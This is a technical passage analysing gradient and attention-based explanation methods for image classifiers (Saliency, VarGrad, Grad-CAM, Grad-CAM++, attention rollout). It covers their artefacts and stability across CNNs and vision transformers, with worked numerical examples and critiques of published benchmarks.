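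CNNs have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A patch embedding is a convolution whose stride, the distance it moves at each step, equals its width. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a stride of 2 and a 2×2 kernel that contains three entries of 1 and one of −1. On a 16×16 image of ones, the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2×2 block and 1 at the other three, although all the pixels are identical. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains that the backward pass of a strided convolution spreads each output's gradient over the input through the same kernel, which produces the checkerboard. ResNet-50 also contains convolutions with a 1×1 kernel and a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out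 that these pass gradient to only a quarter of the positions, on a fixed grid.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the fine-grained noise in a ResNet variant to its downsampling layers. The noise rose at each max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small square, and fell when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. It also rose at the max-pooling layers in an untrained copy of the network, so it comes from the design and not from training.

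Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the most rapid variations out of the gradient. On ResNet-50, this raised Saliency's faithfulness score, which they compute by restoring and removing pixels, from 0.18 to 0.28. The filter helped the ViT less, and they suggest this is because transformers have no pooling or striding. But the ViT's patch embedding is a strided convolution. The filter may help less partly because the ViT's grid repeats only 14 times across the image, compared with 112 times for a two-pixel checkerboard. Removing such a coarse grid would also remove much of the object's shape.

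Averaging gradients doesn't remove the patch grid either. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) shows SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps of plain vision transformers in which the patches are still visible. Both methods average gradients of the form $E^{\top} g_p$. That average is $E^{\top}$ times the mean of $g_p$, so the patch borders remain because the matrix is the same.

Wróbel and colleagues move the photograph instead. They flip it, rotate it by up to 20 degrees and shift it by up to a tenth of its width, which is more than one patch. They compute a map for each of 50 such copies, undo the movements and average the results. The object lines up across the maps while the grid falls in a different place in each, so averaging makes the grid fade. Their method also drops the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights, but in their example maps the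 grid remains after this step and fades only when the movements are added.

The grid seems to affect fine detail more than location. Wróbel and colleagues also tested two B-cos transformers, whose layers are designed to make their explanations readable. One uses ordinary patches and the other starts with convolutions. For both, Input×Gradient put about 55 per cent of its score on the right photograph in a collage of four.

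Some of this pattern reflects how the network responds to its input. The gradient is an exact derivative, so if a pixel falls under a large weight in $E$, changing it does move the logit more. Herdt and colleagues trained replacements for the strided convolutions in several ResNets, which gave smoother maps and hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy (76.05 per cent against 76.15). Yet when they removed pixels in order of score, the replacement networks' maps did 11.8 per cent worse on average. They suggest that the original networks do rely on some pixels more than others because of the stride. A smoothed map may therefore be easier to read but describe the network slightly less accurately.

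### Stability and an average of 73.5

Max-Sensitivity measures how much a heatmap $H$ changes when the image changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{MS}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|H(x+\delta) - H(x)\|}{\|H(x)\|}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $r$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. A score of 0 means the map doesn't change, and a score of 1 means the change is as large as the map. Nishankar and colleagues tried three random changes per image, kept the largest result and averaged over the images. Three tries can easily miss the worst case, so the scores probably underestimate the true maximum.

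| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 | 0.892 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.905 | 3.291 | 1.390 | 1.035 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 | 1.085 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.254 |
| VarGrad | 0.607 | 16.413 | 73.493 | 0.858 |

Every method is less stable on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B than on ResNet-50 and PVT-v2, though the gap to PVT-v2 is tiny for Integrated Gradients. VarGrad on Swin-B is an outlier, with a score about 86 times its score on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to a few images with extreme gradient variance.

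A mean can behave this way when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that rare values are large enough to dominate the total. If 990 of 1,000 images scored 0.9 and the other ten scored 7,261, the mean would be 73.5 and the median 0.9, both close to the PVT-v2 figures. VarGrad is prone to such tails because it squares each gradient's deviation from the mean. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in 24 noisy copies and 51 in the 25th, that last copy raises SmoothGrad's mean from 1 to 3 but VarGrad's variance from 0 to 96.

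The median would show whether Swin's maps are unstable in general or only on a few photographs, but none is published for this cell. The caption to the stability scores refers readers to a table for the missing median, but that table covers only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

The idea that a handful of images explains the mean of 73.5 also conflicts with the stated method. Nishankar and colleagues state that every map runs from 0 to 1. A 224×224-pixel map would then have at least one entry of 1, so its norm would be at least 1, and two such maps could differ by at most 224. No image could therefore score above 224, and a mean of 73.5 would need about a third of the images to reach that limit. Either the instability is widespread or the scores come from maps that were not properly rescaled. A separate rerun of Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1, in which one image scored about 23,000, gives some support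 to the second possibility.

Without rescaling, a change in a heatmap's overall brightness counts as instability even if the pattern stays the same. If every gradient became ten times as large, Saliency's score would be 9 and VarGrad's 99. A photograph on which the gradient hardly varies would also be a problem, because the formula divides by the size of its VarGrad map, which would be close to zero.

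How stable a method looks depends on the measure. Muzellec and colleagues measured the distance between two maps, so lower scores mean more stable maps. On ResNet-50, VarGrad scored 0.003 and Saliency 0.67, which makes VarGrad look over 200 times as stable, but the benchmark puts the two close together. The units probably explain much of the gap, because VarGrad squares gradients, and squaring small gradients yields very small numbers. SquareGrad, a related method that also squares them, scored 0.003 too.

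In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues used several measures, including one that compares the structure of two maps as well as their pixel values. They searched for harmful changes to an image that left the prediction the same, so that a new prediction could not account for a new map. Many methods were still unstable on both CNNs and transformers.

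### Why window borders don't explain it

Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that the figure on Swin-B arises because noise makes tokens near the edge of an attention window cross into the next one, which causes sudden jumps in the gradient. They say they haven't measured this. PVT-v2 has no such window edges.

This can't happen in Swin. A token's window depends only on its row and column in the grid, and the window shift in every second block is the same for every image. Noise changes the colour values inside a patch but doesn't move the patch, so each token stays in its window. Moving the image sideways would carry its contents across window borders, but neither VarGrad nor Max-Sensitivity moves the image.

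Swin's gradient also has no jumps for VarGrad to amplify. With fixed windows, the network is a chain of smooth operations, so its gradient can change steeply but not suddenly. ResNet-50's gradient does jump, because its activation function sets every negative value to zero, but VarGrad scores only 0.607 there. The other backbones don't fit the hypothesis either. VarGrad scores 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows, and only 3.07 on MaxViT, which has them.

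Windows might still matter indirectly, for example if attention within a window changes sharply under noise. A map of where the gradient varies most would show whether the peaks follow the window borders. The cause remains unresolved until someone publishes such a map, or at least the score for each image.

Sampling error may also contribute. A variance estimated from five noisy copies is typically off by about 70 per cent even when the gradients follow a normal distribution, and one from 50 copies by about 20 per cent. Nishankar and colleagues don't report how many copies they used, but the number may have been small, judging by their timings. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds per map and Saliency 32, whereas Muzellec and colleagues found SmoothGrad about 60 times slower than Saliency. However, PVT-v2 presumably had the same number of copies, so sampling error alone wouldn't explain why Swin's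 result differs.

### What averaging gains and hides

SmoothGrad is the most stable of the five methods on all four backbones. Its score is about half of Saliency's on Swin-B and less than a third on the other three.

This stability comes from explaining a slightly different function. Wróbel and colleagues prove that averaging over random noise is equivalent to a convolution with the noise distribution. Applied to the gradient, this means that

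$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives the gradient of the average logit over noisy versions of the photograph, not of the logit for the photograph itself. If the network responds to a faint texture that the noise destroys, the texture can disappear from the map even though it affected the prediction for the original photograph. Opposite gradients also cancel, so a pixel whose gradient is 5 in half of the copies and −5 in the other half gets a SmoothGrad score of 0, while VarGrad gives it 25.

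Averaging over shifted and rotated copies has a similar drawback. If a network's response really depends on where an object falls relative to the patches, averaging hides that dependence along with the grid pattern.

The amount of smoothing is also hard to hold constant across networks. Wróbel and colleagues added increasing noise to photographs and found that the predicted probabilities changed more on ViT-B/16 than on DeiT-III-B/16, which has nearly the same design but was trained differently. The same noise can therefore barely change one network's prediction but substantially change another's. A SmoothGrad map of the second network then describes its behaviour on images that it classifies differently from the original.

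## Grad-CAM: why it suits Swin, strains on ViT and fails on EfficientViT

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late feature map, so its heatmaps don't contain the pattern that patch layers add to pixel gradients. In exchange, it relies on the network computing the logit from that feature map in a simple way. Nishankar and colleagues give the calculation in two steps. The first averages the gradient of the logit over the map's $Z$ positions, which yields one weight per channel:

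$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The second adds up the channels with these weights and clips the result, which means setting negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij}^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

The software then enlarges the grid $L^c$ to the size of the photograph. A cell gets a high score if channels that raise the logit are strongly active there. Because each channel has a single weight for the whole grid, the method assumes that a channel matters equally wherever it is active. The accuracy of this assumption depends on the network.

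### An exact split on Swin

Swin has the same readout as ResNet-50, so its logit is the constant $b_c$ plus the sum of $w_k^c A_{ij}^k/49$ over all positions and channels. If the value $A_{ij}^k$ rises slightly, the logit rises by $w_k^c/49$ times as much, wherever the cell lies in the grid. The gradient is therefore the same at all 49 positions, and averaging it loses nothing. Grad-CAM's channel weights are the classifier's own weights divided by 49, and before clipping the scores add up to

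$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{49}A_{ij}^k = f_c(x) - b_c$$

Each cell's score is exactly what that cell adds to the logit. The same holds for ResNet-50.

Clipping breaks this equality. Suppose a grid has two cells and two channels, with classifier weights of 2 and −1. The first cell has the features (4, 0) and the second has (0, 2). If we divide by two cells instead of 49, the scores are 4 and −1, and their sum, 3, equals the logit minus its bias. After clipping, the scores are 4 and 0, so the total is too high and the map no longer shows that the second cell counted against the class.

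Another benefit of the linear readout is that the channel weights don't depend on the image, so a small change to the image can alter the map only by altering the features. The map also can't be blank if the logit exceeds its bias, because the scores then have a positive sum and at least one of them must be positive.

All of this requires a map taken after Swin's final layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token by the mean and spread of its own values. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues place this step between the last stage and the pooling. If one token's values are all ten times another's, normalisation makes the two tokens equal, so they contribute equally to the logit. A Grad-CAM map taken before normalisation would give the larger token ten times the score of the other.

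### Cells are not pixels

The exact split applies to 49 feature vectors, and each vector may contain information from well outside its own square of the image. Average pooling also ignores order. If the last layer swapped the features of the centre and top-left cells, the logit would stay the same and the scores would still add up to it, but the hot spot would move from the middle of the photograph to the corner. The readout doesn't require a network to keep features in the cell they came from, although residual connections make a large displacement less likely. Grad-CAM puts about half of its score on the object in Swin-B, but this is a finding about a trained network and doesn't follow from the formula.

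Resolution is a further limit, because each cell of the 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels of the photograph. If a lesion 10 pixels across activates one cell, the heatmap highlights a square about ten times the lesion's area. The map is usually enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which softens the edges by blending scores between the centres of neighbouring cells but adds no detail.

Nishankar and colleagues found square blocks in the maps for Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT, whose edges line up with the 7×7 cells. PVT-v2 and MaxViT don't use Swin's shifted windows, so the shifted windows can't be the cause of the blocks.

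Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, try to recover detail from earlier layers, which have finer grids. Class activation maps from such early layers are noisy, however, so their method, RefineCAM, enlarges the maps from a chosen layer $l$ and every deeper layer to the image size and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L_{l}^{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L_{l'}$$

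When the maps from four layers are multiplied, a pixel that scores 0.9 in every map keeps a score of 0.66, while one that scores 0.9 in three maps and 0.1 in the deepest drops to 0.07. The deepest map thus removes detail away from the evidence for the class. But Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication can't restore anything that one of the maps has left out.

They tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using their own score, ARCC, where higher is better. ARCC combines three measures: how much the prediction worsens when high-scoring pixels are removed before low-scoring ones, how little the map changes when the method is rerun on the image masked by that map, and how little of the image the map highlights. The table gives the score before and after refinement for two of the four networks.

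| Method | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

On Swin-T, refinement lowers the score of every method except ScoreCAM, and LayerCAM loses the least among the rest. ScoreCAM uses no gradients and weights channels by the network's response to masked images, while LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each position. These results would make sense if a channel's effect on the logit varied too much across Swin's early grids for one average weight to describe it well. Domeniconi and colleagues don't test that explanation.

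Even the gains on ResNet-18 don't show that RefineCAM improves on an ordinary heatmap, because each comparison starts from a map of the shallowest stage, whereas people normally use the deepest. Multiplication also concentrates a map, which helps with ARCC's third measure even if the remaining pixels are the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't include plain Grad-CAM, so it is no reason to replace the 7×7 map on Swin.

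### Choosing a layer in the plain vision transformer

On ViT-B/16, a Grad-CAM map computed from the final patch tokens would be blank. The classifier uses only the class token, which patch tokens can't affect after the last attention step, so every channel weight is zero. Nishankar and colleagues instead use the normalised tokens that enter the last attention step. There, each patch does affect the logit, but by an amount that depends on how much the class token attends to it. Grad-CAM discards this difference when it averages the gradient across patches.

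Grad-CAM's scores on a ViT are not shares of the logit, even before clipping. Suppose there are two patches with a single feature, the attention weights are fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, and the logit equals what the class token receives. If both patches have a feature value of 1, they contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the logit. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by the average gradient, 0.5, so it scores both patches 0.5. If the first patch has a value of 2 and the second 0, the contribution is 1.8, but the scores add up to only 1.

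The map also omits whatever the class token collected in the first eleven blocks. A residual connection carries that information past the last attention step to the classifier without returning it to the patch tokens. If the network had largely classified a photograph by the eleventh block, Grad-CAM would still produce a heatmap, but it would show only what the last block added. Nishankar and colleagues don't measure how much that is. Their good localisation scores for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 show that the map tends to fall on the object, but it could do so while leaving out most of the computation.

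Stability scores on the ViT also depend heavily on the software. In the main benchmark, which used the pytorch-grad-cam library, Grad-CAM had a mean Max-Sensitivity of 1.94 on ViT-B/16. When Nishankar and colleagues reran it on 100 photographs with their own minimal code, the mean was 0.27. Grad-CAM is nearly ten times less stable on the ViT than on Swin-B (0.20) by the first figure, but slightly more stable on the ViT than on ResNet-50 (0.32 in the same rerun) by the second.

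Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the library and the choice of layer. But they describe the layer as the normalised input to the last block in both runs, so if both descriptions are right, the layer can't be the cause. The two runs agree to within about 25 per cent on the other seven backbones.

The gap between 1.94 and 0.27 may come from the code that removes the class token and rearranges the remaining tokens into a grid, a step only the ViT requires. It may also come from a few nearly blank maps in the larger sample, because Max-Sensitivity divides by the map's magnitude. Neither figure is dependable for Grad-CAM on this network until someone runs both programs on the same photographs.

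### Why the maps miss on EfficientViT

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM puts only 27 per cent of its score on the object, while VarGrad puts 57 per cent there for the same photographs. Grad-CAM's failure is therefore unlikely to come from the network's reliance on the background or from badly normalised images, since either would affect VarGrad too.

The HiLRP paper adds a comparison that doesn't depend on outlines. Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 photographs into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when the segment is added to random combinations of the others. Grad-CAM's ranking of the segments correlated with the Shapley ranking at 0.515 on Swin-T but at only 0.077 on EfficientViT-B2, with a margin of about 0.06. SmoothGrad reached 0.321 on the same model. Grad-CAM's maps for EfficientViT-B2 therefore give very little information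 about which parts of the photograph affect the prediction.

The two Nishankar papers give different accounts of Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. The HiLRP paper attributes it to a missing final feature map and describes the heatmap as nearly uniform. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues rule out a missing map by checking the tensor, and they describe a sharp peak in the wrong place. Their sparseness scores, which are close to 0 for an even map and higher for a concentrated one, support a sharp peak. Grad-CAM scores 0.752 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.461 on Swin-B.

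In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, which they say spreads information across the whole grid and leaves the features too flat. They measured the energy of the final features, meaning their overall strength at each position, on 20 photographs. The standard deviation of this energy across the grid was 0.29 times its mean for EfficientViT and 0.56 times its mean for Swin. The energy in a typical EfficientViT cell therefore differs from the average by about 29 per cent.

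*EfficientViT* offers some support for this account by showing that linear attention can't concentrate on a few positions as softmax attention can. But the design compensates by using linear attention only in the last two of its four stages and adding convolutions to restore local detail. A global view of the image can't cause the failure on its own either, since PVT-v2 and MaxViT also have one, and Grad-CAM puts 43 and 60 per cent of its score on the object in those models.

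Flat energy also doesn't imply a flat or misplaced heatmap. For example, two cells with the features (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same energy, but if the classifier's weights are 1 and 0, all of the evidence is in the first cell, and Grad-CAM highlights only that cell. The heatmap could still be misleading if the weighted sum that Grad-CAM plots were also nearly flat, because rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 would turn trivial differences into a bright peak. Measuring how much that sum varies across cells would test this directly.

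Another possible explanation is that EfficientViT's classifier isn't linear. *EfficientViT* mentions only "task-specific heads" for classification and leaves the configurations to the code. If the head applies a non-linear function to each cell before pooling, a channel can raise the logit in one cell and lower it in another. Grad-CAM's single average weight for that channel may then highlight the wrong cell.

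For example, suppose a head computes a logit by summing its responses to three cells, and its response to a feature value $a$ is $a$ for values up to 2 and $4 - a$ for values from 2 to 4. Two cells on the object have a value of 1.5 and one in the background has a value of 4, so the object cells contribute 1.5 each to the logit and the background cell contributes nothing. The gradients are 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so Grad-CAM scores the object cells 0.5 each and produces a sharp peak of 1.33 on the background cell.

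The stability scores give this explanation some indirect support. With a linear readout, the channel weights are the same for every image, so only changes in the features can change the map. In the 100-photograph rerun, a slight change to the image typically altered Grad-CAM's map by 86 per cent of its size on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 18 per cent on Swin-B. EfficientViT-B2 doesn't seem unusually sensitive in general, since Saliency is more stable on it than on Swin-B. Channel weights that vary with the image would produce both results, although unstable features in the last layer could too.

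A single backward pass would show whether a non-linear step comes before the pooling, because without one the gradient must be identical at all 49 positions. If the gradient varies, engineers could take the map after the non-linear step, just before the pooling, where one weight per channel is again correct. Nishankar and colleagues used one layer per network and did not search for a better one, so their result shows only that Grad-CAM fails at that layer of EfficientViT, not that linear attention rules the method out.

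### When Grad-CAM++ explodes

Grad-CAM++ changes only the channel weights. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, whereas Grad-CAM++ keeps the positive gradients and gives each position its own coefficient:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^k \max\Big(0,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij}^k = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

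Here $Y$ is the class score. Second and third derivatives of a large network are expensive, so common implementations avoid them. They take $Y$ to be the exponential of the logit and treat the logit as locally linear in the features. If $g$ is the logit's gradient at one position, the second and third derivatives of $Y$ are then $Yg^2$ and $Yg^3$. With $S = \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k$ for the channel's summed activation, the coefficient reduces to

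$$\alpha = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + S g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + S g}$$

This is safe on ResNet-50. The network's last operation sets negative features to zero, so $S$ can't be negative, and the method ignores negative gradients. The denominator is therefore at least 2 and the coefficient at most one half. Transformer features can be negative, so $S$ can be too, and a negative $S$ can bring the denominator close to zero.

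If $S = -20$ and $g = 0.0999$, the denominator is 0.002, the coefficient is 500, and this position adds about 50 to the channel's weight. If the gradient rises by 0.2 per cent, to 0.1001, the denominator becomes −0.002 and the position subtracts about 50. The same rise would barely change the weight in plain Grad-CAM.

Nishankar and colleagues compared the two methods in the rerun on 100 photographs. The table gives the median Max-Sensitivity, with the mean in brackets. For Grad-CAM++, it also gives the score for the worst photograph and the number of photographs for which the map was constant, with no highlighted region.

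| Backbone | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Worst (++) | Constant (++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| MobileViT | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 1.7 | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 23,000 | 16 |
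| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 70 | 10 |

The instability on ViT-B/16 extends beyond one photograph. The median is more than eight times Grad-CAM's, and the mean would still be about 12 without the worst case. On EfficientViT-B1, a single photograph accounts for nearly the whole mean.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reach of the attention, but their formula and the PVT-v2 results count against this. They argue that under global attention the sum in the denominator has many terms of varying sign, which can cancel the rest of the denominator, while under windowed or spatial-reduction attention it has only a few. In their formula, however, the sum runs over the channel's activations and has one term per grid position in any network. The third derivative beside it concerns a single position. The coded formula contains no higher derivatives, so it can't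 measure how densely attention links the tokens. In PVT-v2, every token draws on the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ is as stable as Grad-CAM.

The readout explains the difference between Swin and ViT better. On Swin, $g$ is $w_k^c/49$ at every position and $S$ is 49 times the channel's average activation, so $Sg$ is the channel's contribution to the logit. The denominator approaches zero only if one of Swin-B's 1,024 channels lowers the logit by about 2 on its own, which should be rare. For ordinary channels, $Sg$ is close to zero and the coefficient is close to one half. Grad-CAM++ therefore amounts to Grad-CAM without the negatively weighted channels, which fits the two methods' nearly identical scores on Swin-B.

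On ViT-B/16, the gradient varies from patch to patch with the class token's attention. If a channel's $Sg$ is −0.1 at a patch with average attention, it is −2 at a patch with 20 times as much, and the coefficient diverges. The average patch gets about 0.5% of the class token's attention, so 20 times the average is only about 10%. If this account is right, the instability comes from attention that concentrates on a few patches, not from attention that links all of them. Recording $Sg$ for the unstable photographs would test this.

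The constant maps on MaxViT probably have a different cause. Suppose a cell has the features (−3, −5) and the classifier's weights are 1 and −1. The cell raises the logit by 2 before averaging, because a negative feature with a negative weight counts in favour of the class. Grad-CAM++ drops the second channel and clips the negative total that remains to zero. If this happens in every cell, the map is blank even though the evidence is strong. Maps that narrowly avoid this would be very faint and would get high Max-Sensitivity scores, which may be why the 22 remaining MaxViT maps look unstable.

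## Attention maps and why they do not carry over to Swin

When Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a ViT's patches, it discards the differences in how strongly the class token attends to each patch. A raw attention map plots those differences. It takes the class token's row of the last layer's attention matrix, averages it over the heads and arranges the 196 patch weights in a 14×14 grid. The map needs no gradient, because the weights come from the same forward pass as the prediction. Jia and colleagues see this as an advantage of attention methods, which they regard as closer to how the network routes information than a gradient computed afterwards. But the attention weights are only part of the calculation that produces the logit.

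### What attention weights leave out

The class token receives the sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is its attention weight on patch $j$ and $v_j$ is the patch's value vector. A raw attention map shows $a_j$ and omits $v_j$. Suppose a network has two patches and two classes, and its logits depend only on this sum.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the value vector on the "boat" logit | 1 | 10 |
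| Contribution to "boat" | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Effect of the value vector on the "dog" logit | 5 | −2 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 4.0 | −0.4 |

Patch 2 supplies most of the evidence for "boat", but the attention map shows patch 1 four times as bright as patch 2. The map for "dog" is identical, because the attention weights don't depend on which logit we want to explain.

A raw map also omits the information the class token received in earlier layers and doesn't show where a patch token's contents came from. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that on DeiT-Tiny, a small ViT, the last layer's attention often gives high scores to background patches.

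In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025) include the value vectors and the class, which attention maps leave out. They multiply each value vector by its attention weight but don't sum over the patches, so the map keeps their positions. They then weight the channels by their effect on the class logit to get one map per layer, and add up the maps. Because they set negative channel weights to zero before applying them, their map, like Grad-CAM++, leaves out the evidence from negative features with negative weights. The method also doesn't trace a patch token's contents back to the patches they came from.

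### Tracing attention through the layers

Attention Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, attempts this tracing. Nishankar and colleagues write it as

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each token forward unchanged. The factor of one half gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final $R$.

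Consider a network with two layers and three tokens: the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order. Let the first layer's attention matrix be

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{so}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+I) = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, only the class token's row affects the map. If that row is (0, 0.8, 0.2), averaging it with the identity gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The heatmap is then

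$$0.5\,(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.4\,(0, 0.6, 0.4) + 0.1\,(0, 0.1, 0.9) = (0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$$

The last layer's raw attention is four times as high for patch 1 as for patch 2, but rollout gives the two patches equal scores. Rollout treats 40 per cent of patch 1's token as having come from patch 2 in the first layer, so it assigns patch 2 some of the attention that token later receives.

Rollout still does not account for the value vectors or the class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds that rollout assumes information flows linearly and ignores the non-linear steps between attention layers.

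### Why rollout maps come out flat

Every row of the averaged matrices sums to one, so each layer mixes the scores again. Suppose ViT-B/16's class token puts 80 per cent of its last-layer attention on one patch, while in the eleven earlier layers every token attends evenly to all 197 tokens. The patch starts with a score of 0.4, but its lead over the average halves in each earlier layer. By the input, the lead is about 0.0002 and the average score is 0.005, so the patch is only 4 per cent brighter than the others.

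The result depends heavily on the factor of one half, which is a convention, not a measurement of the network. If the residual connection had a weight of 0.9 and attention 0.1, the same patch would be about eight times as bright as the others. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication* finds that rollout without the noisy early layers estimates patch relevance more accurately than either full rollout or the last layer alone.

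The benchmark's scores for full rollout on ViT-B/16 are consistent with this. Rollout's maps have a sparseness of 0.126, compared with 0.640 for Saliency and 0.706 for Grad-CAM, and only the masking method RISE produces flatter maps. Rollout's Pointing Game score of 0.64 is not clearly better than the 0.61 for a random pixel, because the margin of error with 1,000 photographs is about 0.03.

Rollout has the lowest Max-Sensitivity in the benchmark, 0.090, and Nishankar and colleagues recommend it where stability matters more than spatial precision. By a rough estimate, though, the pattern a viewer sees in a rollout map is much less stable than that score implies. Max-Sensitivity divides by the size of the whole map, including the even background, so a flat map gets a low score almost automatically. If the attribution scores within a rollout map roughly follow a bell curve, a sparseness of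 0.126 means that they typically differ from their average by about 22 per cent. A change of 9 per cent in the whole map is then about 40 per cent of the visible pattern.

### Making the map depend on the class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf made attention maps class-specific in two papers of 2021. Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, give the simpler version as

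$$\bar{A}_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot A_\ell^h\big)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_\ell R$$

The matrix $\nabla A_\ell^h$ holds the derivative of the class logit with respect to each attention weight in head $h$. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. In the boat and dog example, the derivatives for "boat" are 1 and 10, and multiplying them by the attention weights gives the true contributions, 0.8 and 2.0. For "dog", the products are 4.0 and −0.4, and the second is set to zero, which hides the evidence against the class. The gradient thus reflects the value vectors, the later layers and the class. In a deep network, the products only approximate the contributions, because later layers don't respond linearly to a change in attention.

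Gradient weighting can also reduce the flattening, because the rows of $\bar{A}$ need not sum to one. If a typical row sums to 0.01, a route through one layer's attention has a weight of about 0.01, and a route through two layers has a weight of only about 0.0001. The final map is then close to a sum of separate layer maps, with little repeated mixing.

Chefer and colleagues' original version, TIBAV, multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the raw attention weight. Nguyen and colleagues compared both versions on a ViT by turning the maps into object outlines. The original reached a mean intersection over union of 61.98 per cent, compared with 58.34 per cent for the raw-attention version, so the relevance score helps.

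*There is More to Attention* (2025) describes SAW, which scales each layer's attention by its gradient and then applies rollout. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) still takes its map from the class token's row, so it has the same difficulty with Swin as the older methods.

### Artefact tokens and registers

Attention maps of large ViTs often contain a few very bright patches on empty background. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues linked these artefacts to tokens whose vectors have unusually large norms (lengths). According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), they set the cut-off for a large norm at 150 for the largest DINOv2, a 40-layer ViT. They propose that the network reuses tokens from redundant areas, such as plain sky, to store information about the whole image. To remove the artefacts, they add empty tokens called registers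 to the input and train the network with them, so that it can store this information in the registers instead.

An artefact misleads because the bright patch is on the background and because its token may describe the rest of the image. Rollout doesn't remove the artefact. If every token in every layer puts 10 per cent of its attention on one such patch, that patch gets about 10 per cent of the rollout map, some 20 times the average patch's share.

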